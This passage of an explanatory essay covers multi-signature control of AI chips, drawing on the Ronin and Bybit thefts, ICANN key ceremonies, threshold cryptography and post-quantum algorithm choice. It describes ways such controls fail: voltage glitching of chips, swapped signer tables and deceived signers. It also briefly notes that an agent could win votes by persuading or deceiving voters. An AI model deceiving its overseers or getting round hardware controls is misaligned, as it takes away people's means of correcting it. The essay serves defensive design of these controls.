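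Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine, one short of control. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), Sky Mavis asked the DAO for help in November 2021, when a large number of users was overloading the network. The DAO gave the company permission to sign various transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission.

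Ronin's *Back to Building*, a post-mortem published a month after the theft, traces the break-in to an employee who fell for a targeted phishing attack. The attackers used that employee's access to get into the company's systems and take over its four validators. They then used the forgotten permission to obtain the DAO's signature. On 23 March they forged two withdrawals that drained 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large outflows and noticed the theft only six days later, after a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether. The FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group, a state-sponsored hacking group based in North Korea.

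The five-of-nine rule worked as written, but one company, Sky Mavis, could satisfy it alone. If Sky Mavis had a 5 per cent chance of a serious break-in each year, the annual risk of capture was at least 5 per cent, roughly 1,500 times what it would have been if nine validators had each faced that chance independently.

Sky Mavis immediately raised the threshold from five to eight. That would have stopped this theft, since the attackers had only five signatures, but it also meant that any two validators could halt withdrawals. If each validator has a 5 per cent chance of being unavailable, at least two will be unavailable 7 per cent of the time. The company had originally set the threshold as low as five because some validators were unreliable and kept falling behind the rest of the network.

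Ronin called the small number of validators the root cause. The company planned to eventually have more than 100. *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (The Block, 2022) also reported this goal. I think the diagnosis is only partly right, because a hundred validators are no safer than one if a single company runs 51 of them and a majority can sign.

The Ronin case applies to AI keys better than most blockchain cases do, because the weakness was administrative. An understaffed public institute could easily let the cloud operator sign routine licence renewals on its behalf during a busy month, then forget to revoke the permission. One difference is that Ronin's validators approved even very large withdrawals without human review, which Ronin promised to change. A key holder whose staff read each request would have had a chance to notice that something was wrong.

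### Tracing dependence and recounting

A check of who owned Ronin's validators would have found that Sky Mavis had four. Only a check of who could sign on whose behalf would have found the fifth. An audit of dependence therefore has to follow several kinds of link. For each key, the auditor asks who could make it sign and who could stop it from signing, and writes down every name. In the five-holder example, the results might look like this:

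| Link | Question | Hypothetical finding | Keys within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Who can replace the directors? | One fund controls the chip maker and the cloud operator | 2 |
| Funding | Who could close the holder by withdrawing money? | The developer pays half the oversight organisation's budget | 2, with its own |
| Staff | Who can log in and sign? | One contractor runs security for the developer and the public institute | 2 |
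| Software | Who can change the signing program? | All five holders take updates from one supplier | 5 |
| Devices | Who makes and repairs the hardware? | Four holders use the same model | 4 |
| Delegated permissions | Who may sign for the holder? | The cloud operator can sign for the institute and the oversight organisation | 3, with its own |

The recount then goes by named party instead of by holder. Any party that can make *k* keys sign controls signing alone in practice, and any party that can stop *n* − *k* + 1 keys from signing has a veto. Under a three-of-five rule, the cloud operator and the software supplier could each take control here. The device maker might also be able to, if it could plant a flaw that leaks keys. If it could only refuse repairs, it would have a veto.

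Combinations of parties also matter. The fund has influence over the chip maker and the cloud operator, while the developer has its own key and influence over the oversight organisation. Together, they could obtain four signatures even if the problems with the software, devices and permissions were fixed. The smallest number of parties that can meet the threshold is a much better guide to safety than the threshold itself. In this example, that number is one before the fixes and two after them.

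Some links give only partial control, so an auditor should say how strong each one is. A donor who pays half an organisation's budget can threaten it but cannot operate its signing device, while someone with standing permission to sign can use the device without threatening anyone. I would fix permissions and software first, because they are easy to change and an attacker can exploit them overnight, and then start the slower work of finding new donors.

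The internet's root key has a simple, published independence rule. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* bar anyone from an organisation affiliated with managing the root zone, naming ICANN, its affiliate PTI, and the company Verisign. Representatives are unpaid and undergo background checks, and IANA tries to choose people from a wide range of countries and cultures. It can retire officers after five years, but it replaces no more than one for this reason at each scheduled ceremony.

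Those rules cover employment well and money fairly well, although representatives can accept travel support and a stipend. They barely cover equipment. The officers carry keys to deposit boxes, but the smart cards inside stay at the operator's sites. An auditor would want to know who else could open a box and whether using the card requires anything else.

The delegated permission that thieves used against Ronin was about four months old at the time, so a yearly audit could have missed it. Delegated permissions would be safer if each one expired after a few days unless the holder renewed it, and if the other holders received notice whenever one began.

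### Unanimous states or a weighted vote

Among states, debates over signature thresholds are usually about vetoes. The basic scheme in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* gives every approver a veto, mainly to protect against abuse. No group of approvers can impose a rule aimed at another, because the target would refuse to sign. A larger and more varied set of approvers strengthens this protection.

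The same veto lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide when a limit takes effect. Suppose five states would accept a new limit on training once they estimate the yearly chance of a disaster at more than 1, 2, 5, 10 and 30 per cent respectively. If their estimates agree, a three-of-five rule brings in the limit when the estimate passes 5 per cent, a four-of-five rule when it passes 10, and a unanimity rule when it passes 30. Adding a sixth state could raise the threshold under unanimity but not lower it.

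Unanimity has the opposite effect on proposals to loosen a rule, because the most cautious state decides. It protects the rules already in force, so its effect on safety depends heavily on how strict the first ruleset is. It is also slow. If each state independently accepts nine proposals in ten, five states will unanimously accept 59 per cent of proposals, and ten states only 35 per cent.

The alternative is to require only a majority or supermajority, with some states holding more votes than others. The paper suggests large multinational companies might also have enough bargaining power to get a vote. A cautious majority could then tighten the rules over one state's objection, but a hostile majority could just as easily collude against that state.

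A state is safe from such collusion only if it can block a ruleset alone. The paper gives the number of votes needed for this as *n* − *k*, which is one too few. With 100 votes (*n*) and a threshold of 67 (*k*), a state with 33 votes leaves 67 for everyone else, which is just enough to pass the ruleset. The state needs 34 votes, or *n* − *k* + 1, to block it. Treaty drafters should use the corrected figure, because a state promised a veto but given 33 votes would not have one.

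Weighted votes can also mislead by giving a bloc votes that never affect the result. Suppose three blocs have 40, 35 and 25 votes, and 67 votes are required. The two larger blocs have 75 together and can pass anything. The smallest bloc reaches only 65 with one partner and 60 with the other, so its votes never change the outcome. Lowering the threshold to 65 would make it exactly as powerful as the bloc with 35. Before agreeing to a set of weights, negotiators should list the winning combinations as well as compare the totals.

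The paper predicts that major states would bargain for enough votes to block decisions alone. Weighted voting would then work almost like unanimity, so the paper focuses on unanimity. It acknowledges that states might accept less. Some may want a supermajority to be able to restrain an overly powerful state, provided they are unsure whether they would be that state. A baseline ruleset would also make losing a vote less harmful, because the losing states could fall back on it and keep most of their ordinary computing. They would still lose frontier research, and the paper suggests that a major state probably would not accept that indefinitely.

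Splitting a state's votes among several representatives would not make them independent, because governments would have a reason to make them vote together. Giving each of the five holders one key and requiring four signatures is easier to understand and avoids the 22.6 per cent chance of blocking under unanimity.

### What a test of the code can establish

Software has to enforce whatever number of signatures the holders agree on. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested such enforcement for AI agents that have stopped and may not restart until authorised people sign. Each signature covers the evidence about why the agent stopped and the human decision about what to do next.

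The experiment registered three signers and ran seven scenarios with 1,000 events each. In three scenarios, the code received the required number of valid signatures and accepted them. In two, it received one too few. In another, an attacker with one signer's key forged a second signer's signature, and in the last, one signer's signature appeared twice. The code rejected every event in those four scenarios and gave the right reason each time. Separate error messages for missing and forged signatures are useful because a forgery suggests an attack, while a missing signature may only mean that a signer is unavailable.

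The 7,000 correct results are good evidence that the code counts signatures correctly, but the repetitions add less than the total suggests because all 1,000 events in a scenario exercise the same rule. No test of the verifier can show whether Alice and Bob are independent. If one attacker held both their keys, the code would receive two valid signatures attributed to two registered people and accept them, as it should.

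Fernandez also proves that an attacker with fewer than *k* keys has only a negligible chance of producing a valid approval, assuming nobody can forge the underlying signatures. He adds that the cost of capture grows in proportion to *k*, but this is true only if the attacker has to compromise each key separately. At Ronin, thieves obtained five signatures through one successful phishing attack.

His suggested formula for a majority, half of *n*, rounded up, plus one, also needs care. For five signers it gives four, although three are already a majority. In the independent case, a designer who used the formula would raise the chance of blocking from 0.12 per cent to 2.3 per cent, perhaps unintentionally.

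### Counting supporters instead of money

*Resourced Authority*, the August 2026 proposal for participatory governance, describes a different way to decide how much agreement is enough. People affected by an AI agent spend a special governance currency either to authorise it or to halt it. For each side, the mechanism takes the square root of every contribution, adds the roots and squares the total to get a score. Five supporters who spend 4 each have roots of 2, which add up to 10 and give a score of 100. One objector who spends 36 has a score of 36, so the supporters win even though they spent only 20 in total.

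The agent may start only if the supporters' score reaches a minimum and exceeds the objectors' score by a set margin. It may continue with a smaller margin, so that slight shifts in opinion do not switch it on and off. If the starting margin were 50 and the continuing margin 20, the 64-point lead in the example would start the agent, and it would run until the lead fell below 20. No amount of support can authorise an agent outside limits that safety evaluators have certified separately.

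Under the main theorem, when people act strategically and reach what the paper calls an efficient equilibrium, the agent runs exactly when support passes both tests, with each person's weight based on how much they value the outcome. A side's score is then the total value its members place on winning, multiplied by an effective number of backers. That number is 1 when one person supplies everything and equals the headcount when all contribute equally.

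The proof rests on several assumptions:

- Each participant is a verified, distinct human being.
- Rewards for accurate forecasts depend only on the forecasts, and not on what anyone contributes.
- Compensation goes only to objectors whom the agent has demonstrably harmed, and the amount depends on the harm and not on what they spent.
- People will back their own side up to what the result is worth to them, less a bonus for committing early. The paper takes this from earlier work on crowdfunding and doesn't prove it again.
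- Supporters never stake so much that they would do better if the agent failed to start.
- Everyone knows how much everyone else values the outcome.

The most important requirement is that participants be distinct people. If the lone objector split 36 units equally among three false identities, the score would rise from 36 to 108, enough to beat the supporters' 100. This is another form of the Ronin problem, and organisations are especially prone to it because a company can easily create subsidiaries that could count as separate participants. The formula would therefore be a poor way to weight five institutional holders. It might suit a single holder that represents the public and must decide how to use its one signature.

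Even there, it should not decide on the release of model weights. The paper excludes catastrophic and irreversible harm from its scope, and it treats the risk that an agent will persuade or deceive the people who vote on it as unsolved. An agent could therefore win broad support just by being good at persuasion or deception.

The result of the vote takes effect only when somebody signs a licence, so if one organisation holds the signing key, it can ignore the vote. The paper calls custody of that key "a first-class trust assumption".

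## Creating the keys

Once the holders and threshold are chosen, engineers have to implement the "three of five" rule in a form a chip can check. They can give each holder a separate key and have the chip count signatures, as the five-holder example has assumed so far. They can create one key, split it into shares and reassemble it whenever somebody needs a signature. Or they can use threshold signing, in which the holders jointly compute a signature from their shares without ever assembling the key.

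### Splitting a key with a straight line

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published what is now the standard way to split a secret. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line. The arithmetic here is modulo 11, which means dividing every result by 11 and keeping the remainder, a whole number from 0 to 10.

Suppose the key is 5 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, in this case 3, and gives each holder one value of the line 5 + 3*x*:

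- At *x* = 1, the share is 8.
- At *x* = 2, the line reaches 11, so the share is 0.
- At *x* = 3, the line reaches 14, so the share is 3.

The key is the line's value at *x* = 0. A straight line changes by the same amount at every step, so the key is twice the first share minus the second. This gives 2 × 8 − 0 = 16, and dividing by 11 leaves a remainder of 5.

The holder of one share learns nothing about the key. The first holder knows only that the line has the value 8 at *x* = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would be 8, and if it were 1, the slope would be 7. Each of the 11 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so all 11 keys are as likely as before, and more computing power would not help. Cutting a password in half is much less secure, because someone with one half has only the other half left to guess.

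Real schemes replace 11 with a prime number of more than 70 digits. A three-of-five rule uses a curve with an *x*² term, because it takes three points to determine such a curve.

Anyone who combines the shares to rebuild the key can keep a copy, and so could the dealer who split it. A holder can also hand in a false share. If the second holder gave 1 instead of 0, the result would be 4, and the others would find that the key did not work but not know who had lied. Splitting is therefore better suited to a backup key that people hope never to use than to one used to sign every month.

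### Signing without assembling the key

Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each holder makes up a line of its own and privately sends every other holder one value from it. The holders then add up the values they have received, including their own:

| | Secret line | Value for holder 1 | Value for holder 2 | Value for holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 2 + 6*x* | 8 | 3 | 9 |
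| Holder 2 | 9 + 4*x* | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Holder 3 | 5 + 4*x* | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| Total, modulo 11 | 5 + 3*x* | 8 | 0 | 3 |

The totals are the same three shares as before, but nobody has seen the key or the combined line. In practice, holders also publish commitments, which are disguised versions of the numbers in their lines, so the others can check that the values they received are consistent.

FROST, which Chelsea Komlo and Ian Goldberg introduced in 2020, uses such shares to sign. The Internet Research Task Force published a specification for it in 2024. FROST produces Schnorr signatures, for which a signer multiplies the secret key by a number derived from the message, then adds a nonce to hide the result. Those operations are simple enough for several holders to do separately and add together. With holders 1 and 2 signing, a simplified version goes like this:

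1. The holders pick the nonces 3 and 6. Each publishes a commitment, calculated by raising 2 to the power of its nonce and taking the remainder after division by 23. These are 8 and 18. Multiplying them, again modulo 23, gives a combined commitment of 6.
2. Everyone hashes the combined commitment, the public key and the message to get a number called the challenge. Suppose it is 4.
3. Each holder multiplies its share by the challenge and by its weight in the recovery formula, which is 2 for holder 1 and −1 for holder 2, and adds its nonce. Modulo 11, holder 1 gets 3 + 4 × 2 × 8 = 67, which leaves 1. Holder 2 gets 6 + 4 × (−1) × 0 = 6.
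4. A coordinator adds the two results to get 7. The signature is the pair (6, 7).

A sole signer with the key 5 and the nonce 9 would have computed 9 + 4 × 5 = 29, which also leaves a remainder of 7.

The chip stores only the public key, which is 2⁵ modulo 23, or 9. It computes the challenge itself, then checks that 2⁷ and 6 × 9⁴ leave the same remainder when divided by 23. Both leave 13, so it accepts the signature. The signature (6, 7) doesn't show which holders took part or whether there was more than one.

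Full FROST gives each signer two nonces and mixes them using a number that depends on the message and all the signers' commitments. This stops an attacker from forging a signature by combining results from many simultaneous signing sessions. Signers must never reuse a nonce, because two answers with the same nonce would let an observer solve for the signer's share.

### How a chip counts separate signatures

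With separate keys, the chip does the counting. The pseudocode behind the earlier update example, from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, takes four inputs: the firmware file, a list of signatures with names attached, a stored table of authorised names and public keys, and the threshold *k*. Line by line, it does the following:

1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the firmware.
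2. Create an empty set of valid signers.
3. Take the next name and signature from the list.
4. If the name is not in the table, skip to the next entry.
5. If the name is already in the set, skip to the next entry.
6. Look up the public key stored under that name and test the signature against the hash.
7. If the signature passes, add the name to the set.
8. If the set now has *k* names, return "true" and stop.
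9. If the list runs out first, return "false".

Suppose somebody sends a chip the following list under a three-of-five rule:

| Name attached | Signature | What the chip does | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown company | Genuine | Skips an unauthorised signer | 0 |
| Developer | Genuine | Counts it | 1 |
| Developer | Genuine | Skips a duplicate | 1 |
| Oversight organisation | Forged | Tests it and rejects it | 1 |
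| Oversight organisation | Genuine | Counts it | 2 |
| Chip maker | Genuine | Counts it and accepts the update | 3 |
| Public institute | Genuine | Never examines it | 3 |

The code adds a name to the set only after verifying its signature, so the forged entry does not stop the oversight organisation's real signature from counting. If the code recorded names before checking signatures, anyone who handled the file could block an update by adding invalid signatures under the holders' names.

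The duplicate check compares only names, so if the table listed one public key under two names, whoever had the private key could supply two of the three signatures. Before approving a new table, the holders should look for repeated keys and have each newcomer sign a fresh message to prove it has the matching private key.

The hash covers only the firmware file, so the version number and the type of chip must be in that file. Otherwise, a signature meant for hospital chips might also work on training chips that share the same table. A required seat needs one more line of code, which checks that the oversight organisation's name is in the set before returning "true".

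An attacker can bypass a requirement for several signatures by tampering with the chip that checks them. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes attackers who disturb a chip's voltage just as it checks a signature, which can make the chip accept a false one. An attacker who can change the final result from "false" to "true" needs no signatures at all. The study therefore calls for protection against these glitches and for lockstep execution, in which processors run the same code side by side so that a fault in one shows up as a mismatch.

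### Why visible signatures suit governance

| | Separate keys | One key, reassembled | Threshold signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved? | The signatures show it | The signature does not show it | The signature does not show it |
| Where is the full key during use? | There isn't one | On the machine that combines the shares | Nowhere |
| Replacing a holder | Every chip needs a new table | The holders issue new shares | The holders issue new shares |
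| What the chip needs | Several public keys and a counter | One public key | One public key |

FROST protects best against theft of a complete key, and its signatures can be verified like ordinary ones, so existing chips may need no new code. The drawback for governance is that a signature from the three companies looks exactly like one from two companies and the oversight organisation, so after an accident every holder could deny having approved the update. The holders could agree to save each signer's part of the calculation, but three signers who wanted to hide their involvement could choose not to. With separate signatures, the signers must identify themselves before the chip will install an update.

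A customer inspecting a FROST chip would also find a single public key, and could not tell whether five organisations had generated it together or one company had generated it alone. Separate keys are easier to check because each holder can publish its own public key and sign something with it on request. That doesn't prove the holders are independent, as Ronin showed, but it gives an auditor a list of named holders to investigate.

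When votes are visible, a government can more easily punish a key holder for its vote, and somebody who pays for a signature can confirm that the holder provided it. Secret ballots protect voters from these pressures. Unlike a voter, though, an organisation that approves a dangerous release should have to explain its decision.

With shares, a holder can be replaced without changing the chips' public key, but this may not end the old holder's ability to help sign. In the earlier example, the holders could add the line 4*x* to the old one. Because 4*x* is zero at *x* = 0, the key is still 5, but the shares change from 8, 0 and 3 to 1, 8 and 4. Combining an old share with a new one now gives the wrong answer. However, two old shares still give 5, and nobody can prove that a departing holder deleted its copy. With separate keys, a chip stops accepting the old holder's signature once it has installed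 the new table.

The extra storage hardly matters on an AI chip. At the highest security level of ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant signature scheme, five public keys take up about 13 kilobytes and three signatures take up about 14 kilobytes, a small addition to most firmware. The fuses only need to hold a hash of the key table, as in Caliptra.

Designers can also combine the two approaches. The oversight organisation could use threshold signing among its own offices, and a group of 29 states sharing a seat could do the same. Each would then send the chip one named signature. Outsiders would know which holder had approved but not which of its officials had.

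### ICANN's key ceremony

However the holders share control, other people need reason to believe that nobody copied a key while creating or using it. To provide this, several people can hold a key ceremony, in which they follow a published script in front of witnesses. The best-documented example is the ceremony for the root zone, the top level of the internet's naming system. Computers that look up internet addresses use the root zone's public key to check that the answers are genuine.

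Unlike all the AI schemes above, the root key system keeps complete copies of the key inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that sign without releasing the key. Three of the seven outside officers assigned to a site must supply smart cards to unlock a module, but the officers do not hold pieces of the signing key. Only the backup is spread among outsiders, with seven keyholders sharing it, according to PortSwigger's *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN*.

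ICANN usually holds four ceremonies a year, as IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* records. In a typical one, the root key signs a set of working keys, which then sign the root zone for three months. People at the ceremony have separate jobs:

| Role | Job |
|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Carries out the script, one step at a time |
| Internal witness | Records the time of each step and any departure from the script |
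| Safe controllers | One opens the equipment safe and another opens the safe containing the smart cards |
| Community representatives | Open their own deposit boxes and supply the cards |
| Outside witnesses and auditors | Watch and compare serial numbers and hashes |

The participants take the signing module and a laptop without a hard drive from one safe. At least three representatives collect their cards from the other safe, using their own keys and one that staff hold. Everyone checks the numbers on the tamper-evident bags against the record of the previous ceremony. The administrator starts the laptop from a disc and compares the disc's hash with a published value.

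Once the cards have unlocked the module, the group compares the hash of the signing request with the one supplied by Verisign, which manages the working keys. The administrator then uses the module to sign. Staff seal everything in new bags, return it to the safes, and publish the annotated script and a recording.

A key ceremony cannot prove that no copy of the key exists, but anyone making a copy would have to hide it from a roomful of people and the cameras. The ceremony also creates a record that experts can examine years later.

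The representatives come from many countries, but both vaults are in the United States, one in Culpeper, Virginia, and the other in El Segundo, California, where *Key change* (Branscombe, 2026) places an August ceremony. Each vault contains the modules and the cards, and a locksmith can drill open a deposit box, so the American authorities could probably use the key without any foreign representative's consent. The representatives protect much better against secret misuse by staff, because at least three must attend or knowingly send their keys. In April 2020, when the pandemic prevented travel, some sent their box keys to staff and watched remotely. Staff signed working keys for nine months instead of three at that ceremony so that the next one could be delayed.

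Holders of an AI key should copy the script, the witnesses and the recordings, but not the location. Each of the five holders could create its key in its own country, in front of witnesses from the other four, and read out the hash of its public key. The ceremony should then continue at the chip factory, because a dishonest employee there could make all five ceremonies useless by putting a different table of keys into the chips. Witnesses should pick finished chips at random and compare the hash in their fuses with the one the holders announced.

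### The root key change of October 2026

Even a well-guarded key needs replacing, and the hard part is getting the new public key to everyone who checks signatures. ICANN planned its first key change for October 2017 but postponed it for a year after seeing "confusing signals" from the root server system (ICANN, *The recent KSK rollover summary and next steps*, 2018). The change then went smoothly.

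The second took place on 11 October 2026. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had completed the change as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS. ICANN was still assessing reports that some systems were affected.

Preparation took more than two years. ICANN generated a replacement key in April 2023 but abandoned it, then generated another in April 2024 after introducing new signing modules. It published the new key, signed with the old one, in January 2025. Software that updates automatically waits 30 days before trusting a new root key, which gives people time to notice a false one. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and remove it that March, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers*.

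IANA aims to change the key every three years and to keep each new key on standby for about two years before using it. The standby period lets IANA switch early in an emergency, and regular changes test the software and keep staff in practice. But IANA signed with each of the two previous keys for about eight years. An AI chip arrangement with frequent planned key changes might also fall behind schedule, so its designers shouldn't assume that a key will be replaced on time.

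Missing a change of root key would be worse for a sealed AI chip than for most internet equipment, whose operator can install the new key by hand. A chip that was in storage during the change would reject every later update and licence, unless someone could still supply the handover signed by the old key holders. Loading the next set of public keys at the factory would avoid this.

### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

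A planned key change works because the old key can still be trusted when it is used to vouch for the new one. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement that gave chip designers reason to plan for cases where the old key can no longer be trusted. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws have always been present in the underlying mathematics, so better programming would not remove them.

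The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers and use different mathematics from the affected algorithms. Both companies will move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, starting with critical systems.

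Three days earlier, the NSA had told operators of US national security systems to speed up the same move and to identify equipment that nobody can patch. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency's advisory treated the ability to replace an algorithm as at least as important as the algorithm's strength. The NSA also warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

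An AI chip with a permanently fixed algorithm is equipment of that kind. If somebody finds a practical way to calculate private keys from public ones, a three-of-five rule gives no protection when all five holders use the same algorithm, because the attacker can produce every signature without them. The holders cannot safely recover by signing a table of new keys, because the chip would also accept the attacker's table. Petrie's proposed off-switch would be especially hard to fix, since its public key is part of the wiring in thousands of places.

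Nobody can install a forged update until an attack on the signature algorithm exists, whereas a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once the encryption can be broken. The holders therefore have until such an attack exists to move every chip to a new algorithm, although they may not know when that will be.

Designers need to plan several years ahead. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take five and a half to eight years to develop and spread, so an algorithm chosen in December 2026 would still have to be secure in the early to mid-2030s.

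### Choosing an algorithm that may fail

NIST published two post-quantum signature standards in August 2024. ML-DSA relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions where certain searches seem extremely hard. SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. NIST has also selected FN-DSA, another lattice scheme, but on 30 November CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) did not list it among the current lattice standards.

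The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) was assessing a separate set of results from Anthropic, which are unrelated to the new weaknesses, according to the December statement. These results include a quantum attack on some problems involving structured lattices, the kind that ML-DSA uses. At the sizes in NIST's standards, the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from feasible. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, agrees that the attack does not break lattice-based cryptography. But the attack shows that larger lattices would add less security against quantum computers than experts had believed, and CIRG expects people to improve it soon.

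Newer signature schemes can fail faster. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that a Claude model had significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. NIST was still evaluating HAWK, and the model's research took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

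CIRG recommends continuing the move to post-quantum algorithms, using the highest security level each application can support, and making each scheme easy to replace. It also encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics. For a governance key, each holder could sign every update with both ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, and the chip would count that holder's approval only if both signatures were valid, so a forger would have to break both schemes.

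Caliptra already requires paired signatures, but one of each pair is conventional. If the conventional algorithm is one of those with the unnamed weaknesses, the pair may be little stronger than its quantum-resistant signature alone. SLH-DSA is a better partner for ML-DSA because it relies on a hash function, which adds almost no new assumption. The chip already depends on a hash function to identify the firmware, and if that function failed badly enough, no signature scheme could protect the chip.

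SLH-DSA signatures are large, at about 30 kilobytes for the most compact version at the highest security level. Three holders signing with both schemes would add roughly 100 kilobytes to an update, which is tolerable for firmware but awkward for a tiny circuit that checks a licence. Older hash-based schemes such as LMS have much smaller signatures, but each private key can sign only a limited number of times. A holder who restored an old backup and reused part of the key could make forgery possible.

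Both algorithms have to be in the chip's permanent start-up code from the beginning. If one is broken, the holders could then use the other to retire it, and the chip would burn a fuse so that nobody could restore it. This emergency procedure needs its own rule, because a chip that always requires both signatures would still accept forged signatures from the broken algorithm, leaving only the other to protect it. The holders should be able to add a replacement algorithm while the remaining one still protects the chip.

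Threshold signing is less mature than separate signatures. FROST relies on mathematics that a large quantum computer could break, so it does not meet the rule that new US national security purchases must be quantum-resistant from 1 January 2027. In a call redrafted in March 2025, NIST asks researchers to submit threshold schemes for public analysis, but the call does not itself set a standard. Hash-based signatures are particularly hard to share because a hash function scrambles its input, so holders cannot each hash a share of the key and add the results, the way they add partial signatures in FROST. Separate signatures avoid this problem because each holder can use a standard algorithm independently, and the chip only has to count the signatures.

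## Checking a request before signing it

If the keys and algorithms are sound, a valid signature shows that someone with the private key approved a particular string of bits, but not that they understood the request. A key holder who misreads a dangerous update produces the same signature as one who studied it carefully.

### What the signer never sees

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Governable AI*, propose a separate module that checks every command an AI system issues, for instance to a car's brakes, against rules that people have signed. Signing and loading a set of rules takes ten steps. The first six happen at the signer's terminal:

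1. The signer plugs a USB key, whose built-in chip stores the private key, into an offline terminal.
2. The signer starts the signing program and asks it to sign the rules.
3. The program computes the hash of the rules.
4. The program sends the hash to the chip.
5. The chip signs the hash.
6. The program collects the signature.

In the last four steps, someone copies the rules and the signature to the module, which checks them much as an AI chip checks an update.

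The chip receives only a short number, which reveals nothing about the file's contents. The signer may know little more, because no step requires anyone to read the rules on the terminal or compare their hash with one computed elsewhere. If someone had already put the wrong file on the terminal, all ten steps would still succeed. The signer also never sees the formal logic that the module runs, which its interpreter produces from rules written in near-ordinary language.

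Wang and colleagues protect the terminal by keeping it offline and using a security chip to check its software, and it can be switched off between uses. In their tests, the system refused to load rule files that had changed after signing. But they assume that people can write sound rules and treat gaps in the rules as outside the paper's scope. That is reasonable for their main experiment, in which an AI planned routes on small maps and had to stay on the road, but much less so for a rule about how large a training run may safely be.

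They suggest requiring signatures from M of N people as an extra safeguard. Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, had that safeguard in February 2025.

### How three signers gave away $1.46 billion

Bybit kept ether, a digital currency, in a reserve wallet that needed signatures from three of six people, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). The signers prepared a transfer on a website run by another company, Safe. Each then approved it on a hardware wallet, a device that stores a private key.

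North Korean hackers attacked the website. On 4 February they took over the laptop of a Safe developer who had downloaded a malicious project, as The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) recounts, and used the developer's credentials to reach Safe's servers. They worked during the developer's normal hours to avoid notice, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*. They then added code to the website that left other customers' transfers alone. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstructed what it did when a Bybit signer approved a transfer:

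1. It saved a copy of the real request.
2. It replaced the request with the hackers' own and sent that to the hardware wallet.
3. Once the signer had approved it, the code put the real request back on the page and kept the signature for the false one.

On 21 February, Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, and two colleagues approved what they believed was a routine transfer out of the reserve wallet. Zhou signed last. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, the web address was genuine and the page showed the right destination, but he did not check the data on his hardware wallet.

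Checking the request might not have been enough. Curvegrid notes that basic models of the device cannot decode such a request into readable details. The false request resembled a transfer of zero tokens. Rivas and colleagues think the most important change was a field that was set to 1 instead of the 0 in an ordinary ether transfer, but Bybit had deliberately signed a similar request with a 1 in January.

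The signers had in fact approved new software that gave the hackers sole control of the wallet. Without needing any more signatures, the hackers took 401,347 ether and smaller amounts of other tokens, worth about $1.46 billion in total. Two minutes after the false transaction went through, they restored the website's original code, but investigators found the altered version saved in all three signers' browsers, according to Finance Magnates. The Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025) reports that Zhou learned of the theft about half an hour after signing, when his finance chief called him.

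An update to an AI chip could do the same thing. Key holders who thought they were changing a training limit might install a new table of authorised signers, and the chip would no longer require their signatures.

### Several signers, one check

All three Bybit signers relied on the same web page, so a single change to that page deceived them all. Better protection for their private keys would not have helped, because nobody stole a key.

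A shared summary causes the same problem. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20 per cent chance of missing a fault. If they work separately, all three will miss it 0.8 per cent of the time. If they all rely on one summary that leaves out the fault 10 per cent of the time, the chance that all three miss it rises to 10.7 per cent. Adding two more reviewers who rely on the same summary would lower that only to just over 10 per cent.

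Holders of an AI key may be more tempted to rely on a summary than Bybit's signers were, because reading firmware takes days. All five could also end up using the same AI model to review the code, and any flaw it overlooked would then get past all of them. A model made by the developer requesting the change would be an especially poor choice.

The security firm Trail of Bits recommends in *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) that each signer compute the hash on a separate, secure computer and compare it, byte by byte, with the one on the hardware wallet. Rivas and colleagues add that an automatic check against preset policies might have prevented the Bybit theft. For AI chips, such a check could flag any update that changes the table of signers, regardless of how the update is summarised.

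### A review procedure

For an ordinary request, the holders could work through these steps in order:

1. The requester states in plain words what will change, on which chips and why.
2. Each holder receives the source code, reads the changes and builds the firmware itself.
3. The requester hands over its evaluation evidence, including unfavourable results, and the holders repeat some of the tests.
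4. Each holder computes the hash of the file it built, and the holders compare hashes over a channel that the requester doesn't run.
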